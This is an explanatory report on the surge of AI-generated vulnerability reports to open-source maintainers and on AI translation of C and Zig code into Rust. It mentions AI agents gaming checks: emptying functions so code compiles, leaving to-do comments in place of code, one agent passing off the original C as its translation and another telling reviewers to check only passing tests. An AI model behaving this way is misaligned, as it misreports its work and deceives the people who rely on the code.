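Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. On GitHub, which hosts code for millions of projects, private vulnerability reports rose from a few hundred a week in January to more than 3,000 a week in May.

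Many of the early AI reports were nonsense. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer showed one about a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The newer reports are mostly well written and technically correct, and they take longer to deal with. Assessing one takes hours to days. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, though the reports rarely include a fix.

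The security firm Forescout measured how long checking took in a study of networking software, described in Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Automated analysis took about 10 hours. Validation took about 80 more and confirmed 99 of 312 candidates as vulnerabilities. If those 80 hours were all staff time, checking took about 48 minutes for each confirmed vulnerability, before any repair began.

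Many reports are also duplicates, because different people run the same tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that duplicates had made the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

Some projects have responded by temporarily refusing security reports. curl accepted none in July so that its maintainers could rest after months of heavy work, and reopened on 3 August, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. The OpenJS Foundation, which issues CVEs for JavaScript projects, followed curl's example from 17 September to 6 October. In *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026), one of the people involved explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. No emergency came up during the break. The foundation still published 34 CVEs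 in September, a monthly record, all of them before the 17th. Google stopped taking new reports for its open-source reward programme on 1 October, after a surge in invalid ones, and will reconsider early in 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

The share of triaged reports that prove useful varies widely between projects. OpenSSL counted roughly 400 reports and 43 CVEs, or about nine reports per CVE. According to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), a Russian news report, wolfSSL received 74 reports from Anthropic, of which two were false and only five led to CVEs. At curl, Stenberg had rejected more than half of the Anthropic reports he had analysed by November. But he credits Anthropic's scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years, so he can't safely ignore its reports.

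Anthropic launched that scanner, OSS Scanner, as a free service in October. It emails the model's findings to maintainers who sign up, without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to disclose and 11 real but already reported or known, and rejected one. Those results are far better than curl's, but the testers applied Anthropic's criteria, while Stenberg decides what counts as a vulnerability in curl.

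Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation praised Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, especially those with a working exploit that an engineer can run straight away. But Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that already keep up with their verified serious reports, and it would only lengthen the queue at an overloaded project.

### Project Glasswing's open-source ledger

Anthropic's ledger of flaws in open-source software is the most detailed public record of such a queue. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidate flaws, and the ledger listed 7,349 findings.

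Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is the most thorough criticism of these results. It excludes duplicates and withdrawn entries, which leaves 5,276 findings. Anthropic sent many of these to maintainers without an independent check, although Poireault describes them as validated, unique vulnerabilities. The ledger marked only 217 of the findings as fixed. Of the rest, Anthropic had reported 4,866 and had yet to report 193.

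Garrity called this "a staggering failure". He pointed out that since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates and the ledger had gained 15 fixes. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared, but its dashboard and the accompanying notes contain an answer to part of the criticism.

| On 2 November 2026 | Ledger, as VulnCheck counts it | Anthropic's dashboard |
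|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 217 (4%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no fix recorded | 4,866 | 4,458 |

The two counts of reported flaws are almost the same, but the dashboard has nearly three times as many fixes. Disclosure windows may explain the gap. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its window closes, so the ledger may still list a flaw as reported after maintainers have fixed it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted a similar gap in September, when the dashboard had 421 fixes and the ledger 202. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the next two months.

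Even 629 may be too low, because it includes only the fixes Anthropic knows about, and maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory.

Many of the reports were also recent. About 2,800 were not on the ledger in early September, so their maintainers had probably had less than 90 days to fix them. The older reports are a fairer test. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May, and even if all 629 fixes were for that group, about 60% of it had no recorded fix more than five months later. Some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting, which would lower that share somewhat. But some of the 629 fixes must be for later reports, which would raise it.

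Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the growing number of duplicates does not support Garrity's inference that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's findings wait. Better evidence for his point is that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

The duplicates still made work for maintainers, some of whom must have read about the same flaw twice. In October Anthropic said it had sent out nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). The November dashboard has only 3,225 because Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the count.

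Maintainers also cannot rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to fix first. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Anthropic says the pace is slow mainly because independent human review limits how much it can report. Findings also wait after review. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had been sent to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the others. It also considers how many reports a maintainer already has.

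### Companies that repair their own code

Glasswing's partners have reported more than 9,300 patches, about 15 times the dashboard's total. Most of the difference is probably because a company that searches its own software can assign paid engineers to fix the flaws and tell them to drop other work. The partners' total is therefore weak evidence of how quickly open-source projects could fix the same number of flaws.

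Even rich companies fall behind. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May. In April, Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in just one program, SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. Mythos was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and a manager begged the engineers to clear those from April. They had about two weeks, because Microsoft expected the rest of the world to catch up by 31 May.

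Microsoft worked on the critical and important bugs first and planned to fix the "moderate" ones eventually. The internal documents did not mention low-severity bugs. Prioritizing bugs by severity is normal practice, but it has become riskier because Mythos can combine several lesser bugs into one attack.

### Reports that come with a fix

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried giving maintainers fewer, better reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, including the image editor ImageMagick and the networking library Netty.

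Microsoft's MDASH system began with 9,791 candidate flaws, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced the flaws by hand and worked out repairs, spending about two days per project on average, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That comes to at least 12 working days, or roughly an hour per report sent. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws.

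Maintainers fixed 56% of the flaws in the trial, against 12% on Glasswing's dashboard. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the proposed fixes contributed to the difference. All six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund, and people had checked every report, whereas Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of its reports without an independent check. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the trial's higher rate, because the trial sent more to each project, about 16 against Anthropic's average of about seven. Anthropic's reports were probably less evenly spread, though.

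GitHub's security researchers claim an even higher fix rate, 95%, for their ordinary work. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), one of them, Peter Stöckli, explains that a person checks each report, answers the maintainers' questions and helps write and test the fix. The 95% is GitHub's own figure, and the team chooses what to report. But I'd expect a high rate if maintainers' lack of time is holding up repairs, because this help saves them a lot of it. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to understand a report. A Netty maintainer said repairs depend entirely on the limited time maintainers have.

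### From a fix to a release

Only 14 of the trial's 55 fixes were in official releases by 15 November. The other 41 were in the projects' code but hadn't yet reached ordinary users.

Some fixes miss the release altogether. Developers usually make changes on a project's main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version. If users are still running an older version, somebody has to copy the fix into that version too, which is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, says he found well-known projects that had fixed serious flaws on the main branch but not in the latest release. Attackers can find these flaws easily because the fix is in the project's public history, often with a reference to the security advisory. By his own count, Nisimi's results number in the thousands. He blames small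 teams that have no working automation for backports, and often only the maintainers know which versions they still support.

Users also need to hear about a fix. GitHub's database of security advisories feeds automatic alerts to millions of projects. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026) reports that the database published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, up from about 270 a month two years earlier. Even so, some new advisories took weeks to appear. GitHub uses AI to research the entries, but a person makes every decision, because skipping the checks would send out more false alerts. An earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025), found that when CVEs are late or missing, projects that depend on the software don't learn promptly that they need to update.

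Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready has also become harder. The research firm Calif found serious flaws in PHP and Java, and both leaked before the agreed date, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). PHP's developers had to rush out their release in October. When the Java flaw leaked in November, Calif announced it early, and the fixes came out that afternoon.

Under the Linux kernel's rules, a flaw found with AI counts as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same one within a day, according to It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. The fix and its description go to public mailing lists, while the report and the input that triggers the flaw go privately to the maintainers. This gets the fix into the code sooner, but it also lets attackers read the fix sooner.

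### Installation, and attackers who read the patches

"Patched" on Anthropic's dashboard means that maintainers have released a fix, and Anthropic notes that this doesn't guarantee wide installation. The credit rating firm Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the magazine *Infosecurity*.

The Java flaw shows why installation can be slow even for a well-run organisation. The flaw was in the Java runtime, the program that runs programs written in Java. Companies often package each application in a container image with its own copy of the runtime, so they have to replace every copy. Tools that check an application's libraries for known flaws don't detect this one. Until they install the fix, administrators can protect the computer by starting Java with a setting that turns off the faulty code.

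Some equipment is much harder to update. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions connected devices that run for 20 years, with forgotten ones creating the most risk. In the same week, SonicWall urged customers to replace its sixth-generation firewalls immediately. Because a firewall controls what can enter a network, replacing one costs money and takes planning, no matter how good AI is at finding its flaws.

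Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster at turning published patches into working attacks. Google has found at least one operation that now does this without a human. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, at roughly $2,000 each. If an attacker needs hours and the typical owner needs three months to install a patch, most computers stay exposed for almost all of that time. The attack on print-management servers in August began four days after disclosure.

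Other attackers exploit flaws before there is a patch to study. A group that Google suspects of links to China exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages companies' virtual computers, for more than two months before the maker, Broadcom, released a fix. Installing fixes faster could not have protected customers during that time, but finding the flaw earlier could have. Better discovery therefore matters most for flaws that attackers know about and maintainers don't.

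### What AI can speed up

Some companies have already automated much of their triage. HackenProof, which runs reward programmes for people who find flaws in cryptocurrency software, says AI now handles 70% of submissions with no human involved (Ng, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). The larger platform HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. These are probably the easiest reports to deal with. HackenProof's 70% figure also does not measure how many real flaws the AI wrongly dismissed.

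AI can speed up repairs too. GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says customers who received AI-written suggestions cleared their backlog of security fixes four times as fast as people working alone. GitHub sells the tool that writes these suggestions, and the customers were repairing their own code. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), Oliveira also warns companies against turning a backlog of alerts into a backlog of proposed changes that someone must review.

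In an experiment in 13 open-source projects, progress also depended most on how quickly the human maintainers made decisions, according to Syme's *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance*. An AI agent helped close 578 issues, and the projects typically closed issues eight times as fast as before. These were general maintenance tasks in largely dormant projects, so security fixes might not speed up as much.

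Money can buy some of that human time. AI and technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have given $12.5 million to two Linux Foundation security initiatives that help maintainers handle reports. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, says in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that grants alone won't solve the problem. Maintainers also need people to help with triage, as the Microsoft researchers did in the trial.

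AI has helped least with installing fixes. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. A hospital that does this can get a fix sooner, but its own staff have to test it, and they still have to wait until nobody needs the machine to install it.

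## Translating old code into memory-safe languages

Every fix described so far removes one flaw after somebody has found it. Translating a program into a memory-safe language such as Rust removes almost all of its memory errors at once, including those nobody has found. Users still have to install the translated program, but only once, while patches for the same errors might come out one at a time for years. However, a patch usually changes a few lines, whereas a translation replaces a whole program that mostly works, and the replacement may contain new mistakes.

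### What C accepts and Rust rejects

These four lines of C contain two memory errors. The number `n` comes from a file, and an attacker has set it to 250.

```c
char *row = malloc(200);   // ask for a block of 200 bytes
row[n] = 'x';              // write outside the block
free(row);                 // give the block back
row[0] = 'y';              // use it anyway
```

A C compiler turns them into a program that runs. The closest Rust version looks like this:

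```rust
let mut row = vec![0u8; 200];
row[n] = b'x';             // the program stops here
drop(row);
row[0] = b'y';             // the compiler rejects this line
```

The Rust compiler rejects the program because of the last line. In Rust, every block of memory has one owner, in this case the variable `row`. The `drop` function takes ownership of the block and frees it, so the program can no longer use `row`. Other code can borrow a block, but the compiler rejects any borrow that could outlast the block.

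If the programmer deletes the last line, the program builds. The compiler can't determine `n` in advance, so it adds a check that compares `n` with the length of the block every time the program runs. When `n` is 250, the program stops instead of writing.

In a Rust version of the hypothetical image library, the 32-bit multiplication would still give the wrong answer, because Rust programs normally skip overflow checks in released versions. The library would again allocate memory for only one row of pixels. But it would stop at the first byte of the second row, so the attacker could crash the messaging app but not take it over.

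Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as unsafe. The code inside may do a few things that the compiler can't check, such as writing to a raw memory address or calling a function written in C. This line builds, and it writes outside the block just as the C version does:

```rust
unsafe { *row.as_mut_ptr().add(n) = b'x'; }
```

An unsafe block in Rust lifts only some of the language's rules. Programmers need some unsafe code to control hardware and to work with existing C libraries, so a program's safety depends on how much unsafe code it contains and how carefully people check that code.

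### The evidence from Android

Google has been adding Rust to its Android operating system for several years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share shrank not only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

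Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The comparison is rough, because people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code and one flaw is a tiny sample, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Even if the Rust code contains nine more flaws, its rate would be 2 per million lines, a 500th of the rate for C and C++.

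The one flaw was a write past the end of a block of memory, in unsafe code that reads image files. Google caught it before a public release. About 4% of Android's Rust, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Google's engineers write and review this code with particular care, though, and unsafe code from an automatic translator may well be worse.

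Android's results are weaker evidence about translating old code than they seem, because Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust. Developers have already fixed many of the flaws in old code, so translating a million lines of it would probably remove fewer than 1,000 vulnerabilities. Translation would still remove some, since AI systems keep finding decades-old memory errors.

Rust's rules also don't catch logic errors. A hospital website that shows patients each other's records would still do so if it were translated into Rust, and an encryption library that accepts forged certificates would still accept them. Dan Wallach estimates in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that memory errors account for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical C and C++ software such as Chrome and Windows, which leaves about 30% that a perfect translation might not fix. Safe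 Rust programs can also crash. Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025 because a Rust program crashed when an expected value was missing.

### Rules, language models and hybrids

The simplest translators follow fixed rules. C2Rust, the best known, replaces each piece of C with Rust that does the same thing. Wallach gives the example of a three-line C program that greets the user by name. C2Rust's translation has more than 30 lines, does most of its work in unsafe code, and crashes if the user gives no name, as the original does. C2Rust needs no language model and is often faithful on larger programs, but it keeps their memory errors.

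A language model can instead work out what the programmer wanted. In another of Wallach's examples, a C program copies the user's password into an eight-byte block of memory. A longer entry overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right. Google's Gemini translated the program into safe Rust that compares the entry directly with the correct password, with no fixed-size block to overflow.

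Models are less reliable with whole programs. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary coding agents entire C programs to translate. The result compiled and passed its tests, but it covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3% of the test cases. Some agents replaced the markers for unfinished functions with to-do comments.

Hybrid systems guard against this by dividing up the work and checking each part. ORBIT has an agent translate each function after the ones it relies on. Ordinary software checks that each function is present and that the program still builds, and the full tests run at the end. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, ORBIT's translations passed the tests for 22 of 24 programs, and about 0.1% of the code was unsafe. Half of these programs had fewer than about 1,350 lines.

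Another hybrid, C2SaferRust, starts with C2Rust's output and has a model rewrite it piece by piece. It keeps a rewrite only if the tests still pass. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a system that puts one line at the top of each file to make the compiler reject all unsafe code. If the build fails, the system generates another translation, up to a set number of attempts.

Removing unsafe code can introduce other problems. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compared automatic translations of a set of standard command-line tools with a human translation. The newer techniques removed some unsafe code but often made the tools slower and added new ways for them to crash.

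### How often the checks miss a wrong translation

A translation can compile, pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 translation tools that use language models and found only one whose developers had reported testing its correctness check on translations known to be wrong.

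Eleven of the 34 had released both the C and the Rust in a form others could run. Hassnain ran the two versions on the same generated inputs and compared the outputs, ignoring cases where the C's behaviour was undefined. All 11 had released some faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 of roughly 1,000 translations, or about one translation in eight. Of the defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

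The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the check never compared the original and the translation on an input that would show the difference. One function was supposed to calculate hexagonal numbers, the third of which is 15. The Rust version squared its input instead and returned 9, but it was recorded as passing both a fuzzer and a formal verification tool. The verification tool had been set up so that it never reached the comparison. In another case, a command that should print the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

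The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught 20% to 91% of planted bugs, depending on the system. Several of the translators date from 2024, so newer models may do better. Most of these defects are not security holes, but a maintainer has little reason to replace working code with a version that may break something.

### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, started a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in June 2025. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the goal is to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. Six teams are building translators, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates them.

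*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory tests translations. It runs the C and Rust versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their output, error messages and return codes. Teams see some of the programs six months ahead and don't see the rest until the evaluation.

Measuring safety is harder. Existing C programs must still be able to call a C library after it is translated into Rust, so the Rust version needs some unsafe code to handle those calls. The laboratory can count unsafe operations automatically, but a person has to judge whether they were necessary. One team's system produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper never called the function and did all the work itself.

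It's also unclear what counts as a correct translation of a program with a memory error. If a C program overwrites its own data and prints a strange result, a faithful translation would print the same strange result. The laboratory's basic rule is that a translation should match whatever the compiled C program does. For now, the laboratory excludes inputs known to trigger such errors from the automatic scoring and assesses them informally.

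Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, said after the first tests that it was too early to call any team a winner or loser. Those tests used small C programs written for the purpose. Farrukh and colleagues later tried ORBIT on the 13 hardest programs in one of TRACTOR's test sets. It passed nine, a result they place within the range of the six teams' scores.

A translation may pass the tests and still be wrong. Hassnain checked 149 translations that another system, ACTOR, had made of TRACTOR's test programs, and found 36 defective. Of those 36, 26 had passed the hidden tests. Fourteen of the 26 differed from the originals only in how they read numbers, for instance by rejecting a number with a space in front of it.

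Some TRACTOR teams hope to verify translations more thoroughly than tests can. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes two tools that one team is developing. CRISP rewrites C into safe Rust in small steps, using language models for some steps and conventional program analysis to guide and check them. CLEAR compares the C with the finished Rust, using a mathematical description of the intermediate code that compilers for both languages can produce. It is meant for programs that do several things at once, which ordinary tests cover badly because the timing varies between runs. Galois gives no code sizes, pass rates or hours of human work for either tool, so it is too early to say how well they work. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes another team's project, which also combines language models with formal proof.

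### Reboot and the six interpreters

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed results for medium-sized programs, using Reboot, a system built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, are good candidates for translation because that code often comes from strangers.

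Reboot first simplifies the C program by removing one feature at a time, such as regular expressions or error handling, and checking after each removal that the program still works. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the smallest version could do little more than print a message. Reboot translates that version into Rust, then restores the features in reverse order, testing at every stage. Separate agents write the code, run the tests, look for cheating and review the result.

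All six translations passed every test given to Reboot, and none contained an unsafe block. Wang and colleagues also wrote new tests that they did not give to Reboot.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Unseen tests passed | Human interventions | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 79% | 1 | $714 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 79% | 1 | $463 |
| wren | 8,325 | 92% | 8 | $950 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 70% | 4 | $971 |
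| mujs | 17,090 | 75% | 4 | $958 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 62% | 11 | $1,782 |

The drop from 100% to between 62% and 92% is large enough that programs relying on these interpreters would run into the differences, so none of the translations could replace the original without more work. Five of the six were also slower, typically taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long on a test.

Each intervention took about five minutes and consisted of advice to the agents. This doesn't include the time spent on the tests. One researcher spent 10 to 20 hours per program on the unseen tests alone.

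To test security, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. Fourteen disappeared. Four others could no longer corrupt memory but could still make the program fail. The remaining two let an attacker exhaust the program's memory for nested function calls, which Rust doesn't prevent. None of the 20 could corrupt memory after the translation, and Reboot needed no information about them.

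### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a program 23 times as long as Reboot's largest, into Rust. He had written it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves the programmer to manage memory. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he translated 535,496 lines in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which he describes as a Mythos-class model. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that a rewrite expected to take nine months can take more than two years.

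Sumner chose to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, tried the method on three files, then started it on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 Claude agents worked at once. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. At one stage they got code to compile by removing the contents of functions with errors, until Sumner changed the instructions.

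Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One of them noticed that some Rust code freed memory that a C library was still using and would later free again. The code had compiled without errors because the compiler can't check what a C library does with memory.

The project also had an unusually good test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner merged the translation once it passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor.

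Sumner reported in July that about 4% of the Rust code, or 27,000 of 780,000 lines, was inside unsafe blocks. That is about the same share as in Android, and he expects it to fall. Most of the blocks were a single line that dealt with C or C++ code. But Bun also relies on large C and C++ components that he did not translate, including a JavaScript engine and the database SQLite, so memory errors in those remain.

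Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and says the team has fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check that ran in every Zig build disappeared from the finished Rust version, along with a necessary step inside it. In another, Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old Zig mistake that the translation had copied. Rust stopped the program, whereas most of the earlier Zig builds would have written past the end of a list.

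The list covers only what people had noticed by 8 July, before the first stable release in Rust, but the new version had already had heavy use because Anthropic's own coding tool had been running on it since 17 June. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model, but his account is more credible because he gives the number of regressions and describes several of them. It covers only one project, whose owner knew every part of the code.

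### What holds translation back

Better models would probably help translation more than patching. AI already drafts patches faster than maintainers can review them, but it still can't reliably translate a medium-sized C program correctly. A stronger model might pass more of the unseen tests that Reboot failed.

Bun is weak evidence that a stronger model makes a great difference, because too much else differed between the two projects. Sumner spent over 90 times as much as Reboot's most expensive translation cost. He also accepted unsafe code, kept the original structure and had a far larger test suite. Better methods matter too. Without Reboot's feature-by-feature approach, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed twice to translate pocketpy. In the first attempt, the agent tried to pass off the original C program as its translation. In the second, the agent in charge told the reviewers to check only the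 tests that already passed. The same model succeeded once the work was split into small enough steps. Engineers could keep improving such methods during a pause.

Running the models now costs little. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Reboot's model costs were 6 to 11 cents a line, and Bun's were about 31 cents. The $1,000 presumably covers finished, tested software, so most of the remaining cost is in checking whether the translation is correct.

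Many old programs have no test suite like Bun's. Often the old code is the only description of what the program should do. AI can help write tests, but somebody has to make sure they cover the behaviour users depend on. Hassnain's results suggest that researchers often fail to do this even when accuracy is the point of their work.

Software in cars, aircraft and trains also has to be certified. Several suppliers sell versions of Rust that meet the car industry's safety standard, and they plan to meet the standards for aviation, rail and space. Manufacturers can use Rust in such products as a result, but each would still have to show that its translated program is safe. A better AI model could prepare some of the evidence but couldn't approve it.

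Maintainers also have to accept the translation. Wallach says TRACTOR must ultimately convince teams to abandon their C code, and calls the evidence they will need "a high bar". Sumner could decide for himself, but he kept the Rust close to the Zig partly so that his colleagues would still recognise it. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for 20 years may not know Rust, and would have to take responsibility for thousands of unfamiliar lines.

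Wallach would translate parsers first. These are the parts of programs that read files and messages from outside, like the hypothetical image library. He says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++ software. Google has already replaced Chrome's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and a common data format with Rust versions. A parser can be a small part of a program, so maintainers could test the translated version thoroughly and leave the rest of the program in C.

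## Whether fixing more flaws leaves fewer for attackers

Developers who don't translate a program have to fix its flaws one at a time. These fixes may protect people a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many flaws remain, how quickly programmers add new ones, and whether attackers would have found the ones that defenders fixed.

The number of flaws in a program changes like the stock in a warehouse:

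next month's flaws = this month's flaws + flaws introduced − flaws fixed

Two hypothetical projects each start with 1,000 flaws, most of them unknown, and developers fix 30 a month in each. Programmers add 10 new flaws a month to the first project and 40 to the second.

| | Shrinking stock | Growing stock |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Introduced each month | 10 | 40 |
| Fixed each month | 30 | 30 |
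| Left after one year | 760 | 1,120 |
| Left after two years | 520 | 1,240 |

After two years, each team has made 720 fixes, but one program has about half as many flaws as before and the other has 24% more. In real projects, outsiders usually see only the fixes.

Which flaws the developers fix also matters. Suppose attackers would find 10 of the original 1,000 within a year. If the developers fix 100 effectively at random, they will remove one of those 10 on average. If they search in the same places as the attackers, they may remove most of the 10.

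### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that the whole effort might not be worthwhile. He imagined a researcher who discovers a flaw that no attacker knows about. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers go after every computer whose owner hasn't installed it. Call the damage from those attacks P. If she says nothing, there may never be any damage. But if an attacker later finds the flaw, the damage will be P plus Q, where Q is the harm done in secret before anyone else notices. With r as the chance that an attacker finds it, reporting reduces the expected damage only if

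r × (P + Q) > P

If the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, r has to be more than two thirds.

Rescorla tried to estimate r from the public record. If people were using up a program's supply of flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. He checked one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux and found no statistically significant decline in any of them. A larger set of 1,391 flaws did show a decline, but partly because recent programs could contribute only young flaws. Even if the whole decline was real, it was slow. The paper gives the flaws' half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted exponential curve implies about 2.8.

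He concluded that the evidence didn't show enough benefit to justify the effort, and suggested putting some of that effort into faster patching instead. He admitted that his data were "in quite bad shape".

Rescorla's formula is still useful, though AI changes its inputs. Models that turn a published patch into an attack within hours increase P, which strengthens his case wherever owners install updates slowly. But he noted that the calculation changes if developers can fix a flaw without revealing it. When Google's daily scans catch a flaw before a Chrome release, P is zero. He also expected secret attacks to come to light quickly, citing an estimate of about a month, but this year's attacks on VMware vCenter stayed secret for more than two months.

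### What happened to OpenBSD's flaws

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD. Rescorla could not be sure when a flaw first appeared, because his database often left out old versions of a program that contained it. Ozment and Schechter read through OpenBSD's old source code to find when each flaw was introduced.

People reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, and 87 of them were already present in the earliest version that Ozment and Schechter studied. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop that chance would not easily explain. A statistical model estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which implies that about 42 of roughly 129 remained. Finding half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years.

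OpenBSD's developers fixed 140 flaws and introduced at least 53, the number later found in newer code. The total stock of flaws therefore shrank unless the newer code contained at least 87 more that nobody had found. That would mean people had missed over 60% of the new flaws, which is possible because some of the code was only months old.

Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, so fewer reports might just mean fewer searchers. They also chose OpenBSD because its developers care more than most about security. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable with time, though today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

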